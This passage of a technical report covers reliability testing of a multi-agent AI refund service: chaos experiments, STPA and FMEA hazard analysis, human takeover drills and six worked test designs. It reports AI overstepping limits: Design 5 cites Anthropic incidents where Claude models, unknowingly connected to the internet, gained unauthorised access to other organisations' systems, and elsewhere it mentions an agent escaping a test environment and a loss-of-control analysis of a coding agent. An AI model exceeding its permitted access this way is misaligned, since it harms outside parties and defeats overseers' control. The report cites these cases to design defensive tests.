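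Chaos experiments should bring some benefit because they run error-handling code, which seldom runs in normal operation. The Netflix articles cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which 92% of catastrophic failures in a set of data systems came from mishandled errors that were not fatal in themselves. The benefit depends on whether anyone fixes the faults the experiments find and whether those faults would have caused an outage.

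Measuring chaos engineering's effect on outages is hard because serious outages are rare. If a company averages four a year, it has about a 24% chance of having two or fewer in the year after it adopts chaos engineering, even if the practice has no effect. A better study would randomly choose which of many teams adopted the practice first, then compare their services' total downtime with that of the other teams. Persuading teams to take part could be difficult, since few Netflix teams regularly used ChAP when it was voluntary.

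The case is weaker still for AI deployments, because outages are only part of the problem. A programme could halve outages without changing the rate of wrong refunds.

### Faults that nobody imagined

A chaos experiment tests only the faults someone thought to inject. The missing directory entries at Netflix are an example, since an experiment on the same service had already passed.

To avoid testing only the faults they already worry about, engineers can draw faults from past incidents, as *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* does. They can also imitate the effects of faults instead of the causes. A full disk, a bad software update and an overloaded processor can all look the same to the caller, which gets an error or a slow reply. Lineage-driven injection also helps, because it picks targets by what a result depended on.

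All of these widen the search, but the tester still chooses the kinds of fault. For agents, the faults have to include believable wrong answers, which can vary in far more ways than delays can.

### Harm to customers

An experiment on a live system can harm its users. A peak-load test at Twitter, described in Huang and colleagues' survey, caused a real metastable failure. An automatic stop would not necessarily have ended the failure, because stopping an experiment removes only the trigger, and a metastable failure can continue without it.

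A stop signal also has to detect the harm. ChAP can count failed video starts within seconds, but a wrong refund may go unnoticed for weeks or forever. A shop that ran such an experiment should list every case in the treatment group so that staff could check them afterwards and correct mistakes.

Defenders of production testing reply that the faults will happen anyway, and it is better to have them happen on a weekday morning with engineers watching. Basiri and colleagues add that no test environment fully reproduces the real one. Alvaro and colleagues prefer production even when a good staging system exists, because only real customers' devices show whether customers got what they wanted, but they accept that the right choice will differ between companies.

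### Shadow traffic, replay and reversible tools

Agents that send payments, delete data or write to customers need more protection during chaos experiments than Netflix's bookmarks do, because a shop may never recover money it has paid to the wrong person, while a customer whose video doesn't start can press play again. But Basiri and colleagues mention engineers who ran chaos experiments on a live financial trading system, so high stakes don't rule out the practice.

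Shadow traffic is the safest way to use real requests. The shop sends a copy of each request to a second set of agents but does not act on their decisions. The shadow payment tool only records what it would have paid. Testers can inject a misread date into the shadow system and count the resulting wrong refunds without issuing any.

The copy has to be complete, however. If the shadow agents write notes on the real order records, the experiment will affect real decisions. If they share the real model service and it normally runs at 60% of capacity, duplicating every request will raise demand to 120%. Shadow traffic also removes any feedback loop that passes through customers, because customers never receive the shadow system's replies and so can't respond to them.

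Alvaro and colleagues found it impossible to replay recorded requests at Netflix because the data inside each service kept changing, different teams updated their services at different times, and repeating a request could itself change the data. The refund service would have the same difficulties. If a tester replayed the coat case on 21 April, the records would already contain the misleading note that the payment tool added on 20 April. The tester would need a snapshot of the records from before the first run, and a substitute for any lookup that an agent didn't make the first time.

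Using tools whose actions can be reversed limits the damage from a test with real customers. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before making a deletion permanent. In the refund service, the payment tool could hold each refund in the treatment group for a day while ordinary code compared it with the original order record, and staff could then cancel any that were wrong.

Some effects of an experiment are harder to undo. The service can't take back a message telling a customer that a refund is approved, so it would have to hold the message along with the payment. The testers would also have to remove the notes left on order records, or the fault could keep causing wrong decisions after the experiment ended. If customers write in to ask where their money is, the delay also creates extra work for the service.

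## Hazard analysis and resilience engineering

Hazard analysis is a structured way to identify faults that a test could inject. Experts work through how a system could cause harm, often before it exists. Resilience engineering deals with the problems that this analysis misses. Both approaches can suggest tests, but neither measures how often a system fails.

### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which no component has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes such a case on the Washington state ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries sailed, the parked cars moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore.

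STPA has four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury or stolen money. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows who or what controls each process, and what feedback comes back. It includes people as well as software. Each controller has a process model, meaning the information it holds about the thing it controls.
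3. List the unsafe control actions. For each action, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Find the loss scenarios. These explain how each unsafe action could come about, for example through wrong feedback. They also cover safe actions that the system fails to carry out.

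STPA requires analysts to state the context that makes each action unsafe, as in "the service pays a refund on an order more than 30 days old" rather than just "the service pays a refund." It also assumes the worst case, so analysts can't drop an unsafe action from the list just because a safeguard exists.

### One payment in the refund service

For the refund service, the losses could be money paid out wrongly and money withheld from customers who are owed it. The hazards are then a payment that the policy doesn't allow and a valid claim that stays unpaid.

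In the control structure, managers set the refund policy and the decision agent applies it by instructing the payment tool to issue refunds. The decision agent's only feedback about an order is the records-search agent's summary. The managers' feedback is a dashboard of completed refunds. Drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a gap, because the managers get no feedback when a completed refund was wrong.

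The table applies the third and fourth steps to issuing a payment.

| Type of unsafe action | Example | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| The service doesn't pay | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing | The case sits in the review queue, and old cases raise no alarm |
| The service pays | The order is more than 30 days old | The summary contains a misread date |
| The service pays | The customer has already had this refund | A retry has a new case number, so the payment tool doesn't recognise it |
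| Wrong time or order | The money goes out before the check is finished | The service treats a missed deadline as agreement |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, since a payment is a single command | |

The last row would apply to a permission that stays in force. If a manager lifted the $200 review limit for a busy weekend and forgot to restore it, the permission would have continued too long.

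No component that could stop the payment reads the original record. The analysts can turn this into a constraint that the payment tool must not pay unless the original record shows an order date within the last 30 days. To test the constraint, they can put a false date in the summary and check whether the payment stops.

Working backwards from the payment showed that any wrong date would get through, whatever its cause, so reaching that test did not require thinking of day-first dates. The example benefits from hindsight, though, and an analyst who had never heard of the coat refund might have drawn the diagram differently.

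### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older than STPA and starts from a system's components. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which analysts divide the system into components, record each one's purpose, and list the ways it could fail, with causes and effects. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above, so analysts can trace a fault upwards through the system.

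The analysts score each failure mode from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. A misread date might score 2 for severity, 2 for probability and 5 for detectability because it is very hard to detect, which gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. An outage of the model service might score 4 for severity, 2 for probability and 1 for detectability because everyone notices it, which gives 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. The misread date therefore has the higher priority.

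The scores depend on the direction of the detectability scale. FMEA normally gives high scores to failures that are hard to detect, as in this example, but Sulaman and colleagues describe a scale on which 5 means that existing controls will very probably detect the cause. With that scale, the outage would score 40 and the misread date 4.

FMEA considers one cause at a time, which seriously limits its use for cascades. It also gives analysts little reason to examine the checking agent in the coat case, because that agent correctly compared the numbers it received. An experienced analyst might still spot the missing record, but without help from the method.

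The evidence that STPA finds more causal scenarios than older methods such as FMEA is mixed. Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods found, plus many others, and took less time and money. But they helped to develop and teach STPA, and they give no figures for this claim. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from each. However, Sulaman had already led an STPA of the same system and might have carried ideas from it into the FMEA. *A system safety approach for tomographic* (2019) found that STPA identified more causal scenarios than FMEA on a radiotherapy system. A longer list is better only if the extra scenarios can really happen, so a fairer comparison would test whether they can.

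### STPA applied to AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list and change events and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending the email are both normal uses of its tools, but combining them causes harm.

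The researchers listed what the user and the other attendees value, defined the corresponding losses, and derived rules that software outside the agent could enforce. One rule blocks any email containing information that its recipient should not see. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change. They then checked the rules in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the attendees.

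The check covered a formal model rather than a working agent, and the guarantee depends on correct labels. If a calendar tool mislabeled the appointment's title as public, the rule would let the title through. The refund service has the same weakness, because a rule that blocks refunds after 30 days can fail if the date it uses is wrong.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They used STPA rather than FMEA because FMEA is less suited to problems that arise from interactions. One unsafe action they found was stopping the agent only after it had produced something harmful, which could happen if approval for a stop takes too long or the warning arrives late. A test that only checks whether the stop button works would miss both causes, so a tester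 needs to measure the time from the first harmful action to the stop.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variation in several activities can combine into a failure. They identified four patterns:

- Safeguards weaken together. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never catch anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the work grows.
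- A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- Code written by the agent becomes the standard against which people and tests judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its work, so they tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the work independently.

The last pattern is easy to test in the refund service. The shop could give some reviewers the decision agent's reasons and others only the order record, then compare how many wrong refunds each group catches.

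Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they couldn't confirm that any of these patterns occurs in a real company. They discarded two patterns, one of which proved unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They expect other analysts to produce different diagrams and different hazards from the same material.

That variation can help estimate how many hazards have been missed. Suppose two teams analyse the refund service separately, one finding 30 hazards and the other 20, with 12 in common. If the teams work independently, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. They have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in a second. Teams that share assumptions will find more of the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

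Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck there. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working systematically through a checklist of unsafe actions. But a model that helps with the analysis may overlook the same problems as the agents it is analysing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses the wider risk of relying on such tools by applying STPA to one of them, treating the language model, its automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers.

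### Surprises and everyday practice

David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, distinguishes robustness from resilience. A robust system copes with problems its designers anticipated. Resilience includes what Woods calls graceful extensibility, the ability to develop new capabilities when a surprise exceeds the existing ones. In the refund service, retrying after a lost message is an example of robustness. Staff would show graceful extensibility if the model service failed for a day and they worked out how to process urgent refunds from a spreadsheet.

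Woods also describes three common ways complex systems break down. They run out of capacity as a disturbance grows, which happened to Waymo's remote workers during the San Francisco power cut. Their parts pursue local goals that conflict with the overall goal, or people keep using a strategy that no longer suits the conditions. To test for the first, a shop could slowly add cases to its review queue and watch what reviewers do before it overflows. They might ask for help, skip steps or start approving everything.

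Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain many small faults. They keep working because people and safeguards compensate, and major accidents usually happen when several faults combine. Cook therefore thought it was wrong to single out one root cause. If Cook was right, a test that starts with no existing faults is unrealistic, and testers should sometimes inject a fault while a backup is already down or the review team is short-staffed.

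Safety researchers also distinguish work as imagined, which appears in procedures, from work as done. The shop's procedure might require reviewers to open the original order record for every refund above $200. A reviewer with 150 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has three minutes for each, and may start approving refunds from the summary alone. An STPA diagram based on the procedure would then show an independent check that no longer exists. Watching reviewers at work, or logging how often they open the record, would reveal the difference.

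### Testing whether people can take over

To contain a failure, a person must notice it, understand it and be able to act. Drills can test each of these separately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation in Australia, proposes a test of understanding. In its hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and other agents then buy materials, book overtime and reserve trucks for ten times the real demand. Testers would put this error into an isolated copy of the system, show a manager the resulting plans, and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the misread number.

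The refund service could use similar drills.

| Ability | Drill | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Add refunds with wrong dates to the review queue, with payment blocked | Share caught and time to the first report |
| Understand | Show staff a rise in refunds caused by misread dates | Time to find the cause, and whether they find the right one |
| Take over | Ask staff to stop the agents and process claims by hand | Time until the last automatic payment, and valid claims completed |

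A small drill can be falsely reassuring. Reviewers who catch all 20 planted cases could still be missing about 14% of such cases, since reviewers with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). People also pay closer attention when they know they are in a drill. Reid and colleagues add that the extra supervision in a pilot programme can hide problems that appear when supervision is reduced.

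Taking over becomes harder when AI agents are also responsible for repairs. In *On-Call is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to incidents first and call a person only when they get stuck. Tane has founded a company on this idea. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), a co-author of the 2019 paper on Netflix's chaos platform, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about one that they can't fix and that they make worse before anyone calls a person. The engineer would then have to understand the original problem and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while they are still making changes.

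This is an experienced engineer's prediction, but simpler automation has already behaved this way. In the October 2025 AWS outage, automatic failover kept removing healthy capacity until engineers turned it off.

A team could rehearse Hochstein's scenario in a test copy of its system by choosing a fault that the agent's usual repair makes worse. The drill would check whether the engineer can pause the agent, list its changes and undo them. Pausing should come first, because an agent that makes a change every 30 seconds would add 30 more changes to understand during a 15-minute investigation.

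Engineers also lose practice. If agents handle 95% of incidents, an engineer who used to deal with 40 a year will deal with two, and those will probably be the hardest. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* described this problem in industrial control rooms. Regular drills can replace some of the lost experience.

### Whether some accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means parts can interact in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling means there is little time or slack to stop a problem from spreading. Such accidents may still be rare. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each one creates new interactions.

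Researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations did dangerous, complicated work with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, attention to small mistakes, and a willingness to let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency; for example, even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

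Neither side's evidence settles the question. Perrow's theory allows for long periods without an accident, so a good safety record can't easily refute it. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know whether others with the same practices had failed. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls involving US nuclear weapons. He found more dangerous incidents than the high-reliability view would suggest, although none had led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and he sided largely with Perrow.

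The two theories suggest different tests. If Perrow is right, testers should treat every new safeguard as another component that could start a cascade. They should also measure slack, such as how long a wrong decision stays reversible. The high-reliability research suggests testing the organisation as well. In a drill, testers could show a junior reviewer two suspicious refunds and check whether that person knows how to pause payments and feels free to do so.

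Loosening the coupling is probably the easier first step for the refund service. It takes little effort to hold each payment for a day so that staff or code can check it, while the high-reliability practices need continual training.

### Lists of failure modes

Experts have also drawn up general lists of what can go wrong when agents work together. Reid and colleagues identify six failure modes for agents that a single organisation controls. The examples here apply them to the refund service.

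| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an unexpected mistake and others build on it | The misread date leads to a refund |
| Communication failure | A message loses information or the receiver misinterprets it | "Approved" means "allowed by the policy" to one agent and "pay now" to another |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models have the same weakness | All four agents misread the same date format |
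| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | The checking agent drops a correct objection after reading the decision agent's reasons |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or will do | The records-search agent leaves out the original date as if the decision agent could see it |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | An agent rewarded for speed and one rewarded for saving money keep reversing each other's decisions |

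The list is useful because failures with similar symptoms can need different remedies. If the decision and checking agents agree on a wrong answer, the cause could be a shared weakness or conformity. A tester can tell these causes apart by asking each agent alone, then showing it the other's answer. If both are wrong alone, the service needs a different kind of check. If one is right alone but changes its answer after seeing the other's, the checking agent should decide before it sees the other agent's reasons.

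Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simplified simulations, a realistic but isolated copy, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm, so an unexpected difference from earlier results is a reason to investigate before continuing.

One suggestion is to multiply the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor. With a rate of 0.5% and a factor of four, for example, a team would plan for 2%. This doesn't work when the simulation finds no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, so it would be better to multiply that upper limit.

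OWASP, a community best known for listing software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025, with cascading failures as the eighth item. According to Fainstein, in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, OWASP defines these as cases in which a single fault "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". The fault could be an invented fact, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. This definition is narrower than the one used for the refund service. The $120 coat refund hardly counts as system-wide harm, although the same mechanism could produce thousands of wrong refunds. "Single fault" also fits poorly with the metastable failures in Huang and colleagues' survey, many of which had more than one trigger.

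OWASP (2025) describes its list as peer-reviewed and says that more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed. That is good evidence that many specialists share these concerns, but it doesn't show how often each failure occurs or whether following the list reduces them. Reid and colleagues present their six modes as a starting point and illustrate them with invented cases.

Categories can also overlap. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides failures into four levels: technical components, operational loops, the agent's conduct, and the network and its governance. One of its examples, an agent that escapes a test environment and affects real systems, involves all four, so two teams could agree on what happened and still count the failure at different levels.

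Lists built from recorded faults have a firmer basis. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 software projects and examined 385 faults by hand. It found that failures rarely stayed within one component, which supports the experts' concern about cascades. But developers had noticed and dealt with these faults, so silent failures are probably underrepresented.

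A direct way to validate a list would be to write it before deployment and compare it with the failures that follow, including any found by auditing cases that raised no alarm. The closest evidence for STPA comes from exercises in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some of these, analysts found the cause only with STPA, but they don't say how many such exercises there were.

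## A set of test designs, worked through

Six tests of the refund service follow from the evidence. They cover a wrong or missing fact, a burst of load, trouble in the model service, a surge of cases for human reviewers, hidden connections between agents, and recovery from corrupted data. In the tables, "established" marks a step that engineers or researchers already use, and "proposed" marks a suggested step that still needs a trial. The loads, times and pass marks are examples, and a real shop would set its own according to how much harm it could accept.

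### What to measure

Six measures cover all the designs:

- The share of components affected is the number whose output or stored data the fault made wrong or late, divided by the total. In the coat refund it was four of seven, counting the records-search agent.
- The added failure rate is the failure rate with the fault minus the failure rate without it, on the same cases.
- The silent share is the proportion of failures that were silent.
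- Time to detection runs from the fault until an alarm or a person identifies the problem.
- Time to recovery runs from the end of the trigger until the service is back in its steady state.
- Harm done has three separate counts: money paid out wrongly, valid claims refused, and hours that customers waited.

The first five are established in some form, and the breakdown of harm is a proposal.

Zhou and colleagues calculate added failures only over cases that succeeded in a clean run. This can exaggerate the effect of a fault when agents also fail at random. If the refund service had a 10% chance of failing on any case, 10% of the cases that succeeded in one clean run would fail in a second. Subtracting the failure rate in clean runs from the failure rate in runs with the fault avoids this.

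Zhou and colleagues report that 20.7% of failures were silent. These silent failures make up 15.6% of all faulted runs with complete records. Testers should report both percentages, because a safeguard that stops only the failures that raise alarms will increase the first even though it causes no new silent failures.

Testers should time detection and recovery separately because noticing a problem often doesn't fix it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error from the system's state. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often a response works. If a run ends before anyone detects the fault, testers should record, for example, "not detected within two hours", because leaving the run out would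 make detection look faster than it was.

### Running each design with containment on and off

Each design needs four sets of runs, with and without the fault and with and without containment. The sets without a fault show what the containment costs on an ordinary day. Suppose design 1 gives these rates of wrong decisions:

| | Containment off | Containment on |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2% | 3% |
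| Fault | 32% | 8% |

Containment prevents 24 wrong decisions per 100 faulted cases but adds one per 100 ordinary cases, perhaps by refusing valid claims with untidy records. If the fault occurs in 1% of cases, the overall error rate is 2.30% without containment and 3.05% with it. The rates are equal when the fault occurs in 4% of cases. The shop might still want containment for a rarer fault, since a customer can appeal a wrong refusal but the shop may never recover a wrong payment.

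Testers should turn containment off only in an isolated copy of the service. They also need to run the safeguards together, because Zhang and Wang found that cancellation could undo the benefit of coalescing.

### Design 1: a wrong or missing fact

This design shows which handoffs let a bad fact through to a payment.

| Part | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Run 300 different cases three times each, with and without the fault, through the same interceptor | Established |
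| Fault | At one handoff, change or remove a fact that decides the case | Established |
| Measurements | Components affected, added failure rate, silent share, harm done | Established, except harm |
| Pass rule | With containment on, no case leads to a wrong payment in any of its three faulted runs, and containment adds at most one percentage point of errors to clean runs | Proposed |
| Stopping rule | End a condition after 20 wrong payments, and halt the whole test if real money moves | Proposed |

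The refund service has six handoffs to test: intake agent to records-search agent, order database to records-search agent, records-search agent to decision agent, records-search agent to checking agent, decision agent to checking agent, and checking agent to payment tool. Testing each handoff once with a wrong fact and once with a missing fact gives 12 conditions, and the clean runs add a thirteenth. Running 300 cases three times in each condition, under each of two containment settings, takes 13 × 300 × 3 × 2 = 23,400 runs. At an assumed five cents a run, they would cost $1,170.

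The wrong fact has to lead to a different refund decision than the true one would, for example by moving an order across the 30-day limit. In half the cases, the error should lead the service toward paying a refund it doesn't owe, and in the other half toward refusing one it does. A wrong date in the database reaches both the decision agent and the checking agent, while a wrong date in one copy of the summary reaches only one of them. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the checking agent's separate copy helps catch errors.

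Testers should follow each run to its end. In Wang and colleagues' sample, errors typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the gap between the error and the visible failure was typically 67% of the run's length.

### Design 2: a burst of load that ends

A burst test asks whether the service recovers without help once demand is back to normal.

| Part | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
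| Setup | Measure capacity, then replay the same arrivals with and without a burst | Established |
| Fault | Send cases at 2.5 times capacity for 10 minutes, then return to 60% of capacity | Established method, proposed sizes |
| Measurements | Refund decisions made on time, queue length, time to recovery | Established |
| Pass rule | The service recovers within 90 minutes | Proposed |
| Stopping rule | After three hours, record "not recovered" and try ways to restore service | Proposed |

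Zhang and Wang measured capacity by raising the arrival rate by 50% every five minutes until a queue began to grow steadily. At 3.388 calls a second, the queue grew by 0.605 calls a second, so the engine was serving about 2.78 calls a second.

This burst adds (2.5 − 1) × 10 = 15 minutes of work, so it is big enough to risk a retry loop if each case has a ten-minute deadline. After the burst, 40% of capacity is free, so the backlog should clear in 15 / 0.4 = 37.5 minutes if nothing sustains it.

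Recovery also needs an exact definition. Zhang and Wang required two consecutive one-minute windows in which at least 98% of new calls got an answer on time and the queue was short and barely growing. The shop's 10,000 refunds a day come to about seven a minute, so one late case would fail a one-minute window. Fifteen-minute windows would hold about 105 cases and allow two late ones. Waiting for two such windows after the backlog clears brings the expected recovery time to about 75 minutes, so the pass rule allows 90.

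Counting refunds is more reliable than monitoring processor use, queue length and memory. By those three measures, the system in Lu and colleagues' experiment appeared to have plenty of spare capacity before the surge. The test should also run at the normal load of the shop's busiest hour. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a system at half its limit failed after a 300% surge, but surges of 25% to 50% were enough to make systems already near their limits fail. Surges of that size are ordinary. In two sets of real traffic records, the busiest ten minutes were 16% to 49% above the hourly average.

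If the service doesn't recover, testers can compare remedies on it while it is still failing. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that suspending work in progress ended this kind of slowdown far more reliably than rejecting new work.

### Design 3: loss or slowing of the model service

This design checks what the rest of the system does when the model service's replies are missing, late or empty.

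| Part | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Send ordinary traffic through an isolated copy of the service | Established |
| Fault | In separate runs, refuse every call for 15 minutes, delay replies to just past the timeout, and return empty replies | Established |
| Measurements | Extra time per case, payments without a real decision, time to recovery | Established, except the second |
| Pass rule | Every payment traces back to a decision and a check that a model produced, and every case gets an answer that day | Proposed |
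| Stopping rule | Stop if the live service slows by 10% | Proposed |

Testers need to count payments made without an agent's decision separately, because the software around the agents can produce a result on its own. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one agent team. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. The refund service could similarly pay a refund without a decision if its code treated an empty reply from the checking agent as agreement. To find such cases, testers can log the identifier of the model reply behind each decision and look for payments without one.

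Seyedghorban and colleagues divide a run's total slowdown by the delay the tester added. A ratio near 1 means the delay passed through without growing. In their simple two-agent demonstration, delaying a model call gave an average ratio of 1.05. If processing a refund takes four model calls, a two-second delay on each adds eight seconds. If the refund then takes 80 seconds longer, the ratio is 10, and the tester should look for retries or extra rounds of discussion. Running times vary even without added delays, so the tester needs to compare averages over many cases.

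During the 15-minute loss, staff should also try to switch the agents off, since an outage can block the controls, as one did at OpenAI in December 2024.

### Design 4: a surge of cases for human reviewers

Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests shows why the people in a system need a load test too. This proposed design applies the burst test to the review queue.

| Part | What to do |
|---|---|
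| Setup | Give real reviewers a copy of the queue with payment blocked, and plant known errors among the cases |
| Fault | Raise arrivals from 60 cases an hour to 250 for two hours |
| Measurements | Queue length, share of planted errors caught, time to recovery, hours customers would wait |
| Pass rule | The queue clears within one working day, no case skips review, and reviewers' catch rate falls by less than 20 percentage points |
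| Stopping rule | Stop if real claims start to wait more than a day for a reviewer |

Suppose five reviewers handle 20 cases an hour each, or 100 in total. A two-hour surge of 250 cases an hour leaves (250 − 100) × 2 = 300 cases waiting. Once arrivals fall back to 60 an hour, the reviewers can clear 40 waiting cases an hour, so the queue takes seven and a half hours to clear.

That calculation assumes customers don't write again while they wait. If one waiting customer in ten writes again each hour, and each message opens another case, a queue of 400 creates 40 extra cases an hour and uses up all the reviewers' spare time. A two-hour surge would leave about 330 cases, which would take about 18 hours of reviewing to clear. A three-hour surge would leave about 525, and the queue would keep growing after the surge ended. The test should cover a form of coalescing that contains this growth by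 attaching each repeat message to the customer's existing case.

Reviewers may also keep up with the surge by checking less, which would lower the share of planted errors they catch. With about 60 planted errors in normal conditions and 60 during the surge, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 90% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 in each. Testers would need more errors in both cases if the reviewers differ a lot from each other, since there are only five of them.

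### Design 5: a check for hidden channels

Agents working on different customers' cases should have no way to influence each other except through records the shop intends them to share.

| Part | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | List every place that more than one agent can read or write, including files, caches, logs, stored memory and tool accounts | Established |
| Fault | Put a different harmless marker phrase into each case | Established |
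| Measurements | Markers found in the wrong case, time to detection | Established |
| Pass rule | No marker crosses between cases in normal settings, and the test finds every marker sent through a deliberately opened channel | Proposed |
| Stopping rule | Halt at the first marker or connection outside the test environment | Proposed |

With containment on, each case has its own storage and access rights. With it off, the testers deliberately open one channel. If they then fail to find the marker, the search doesn't work, and finding no markers in the normal settings isn't evidence that containment held.

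An agent could also pass on information without repeating the phrase. To check for this, testers can run one case many times while changing only the case beside it. If no information passes between the cases, the first case's approval rate should stay the same. This test is a proposal, and it would miss small or rare effects.

Testers should check the boundary of the test environment with an ordinary program, because what an agent has been told about it may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth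 was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from test runs that also had internet access. Testers therefore need a complete list of test runs as much as a good search method.

### Design 6: recovery from a corrupted state

This drill tests whether staff can return the service to a correct state without repeating payments or bringing the error back.

| Part | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
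| Setup | Run a day of cases in an isolated copy, then tell staff only that some refunds look wrong | Established |
| Fault | Plant 20 false entries in order notes and agents' stored memory | Proposed |
| Measurements | Time to detection and recovery, false entries left, true entries lost, repeated payments | Established, except for memory |
| Pass rule | No false entry or copy of one remains, no payment repeats, and 300 new cases lead to no wrong payments | Proposed |
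| Stopping rule | End after eight hours, or if staff need to deal with a real incident | Proposed |

One false entry might be that the European warehouse writes dates with the month first. After a day, agents may have copied it into summaries, notes and other memories, so deleting the original won't remove the copies. Wiping all the memory would remove them but also destroy whatever the agents had correctly learned, which is why the drill includes a count of lost true entries. The containment measure to test is storing the source of each entry, so that staff can find everything that came from a false one.

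Restoring a backup is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

A restored agent may also issue the same refund twice. It writes a new request instead of resending an identical one, as an ordinary program would, so a duplicate check based on wording can miss the repeat. The payment tool should instead identify each refund by order and item, and keep its list of completed payments where the restore can't change it.

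### How many runs are enough

The true failure rate may be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of 1% is just compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at 10,000 refunds a day |
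|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If one run fails, the team needs about 475 runs to support the same 1% limit. It should choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until it gets a pass will approve bad systems too often.

The limit applies only to cases like those tested. If all 300 runs contained a misread date, and one real case in 100 has that fault, the shop would have 100 such cases a day, of which at most about one would lead to a failure.

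### Repeated runs and clusters

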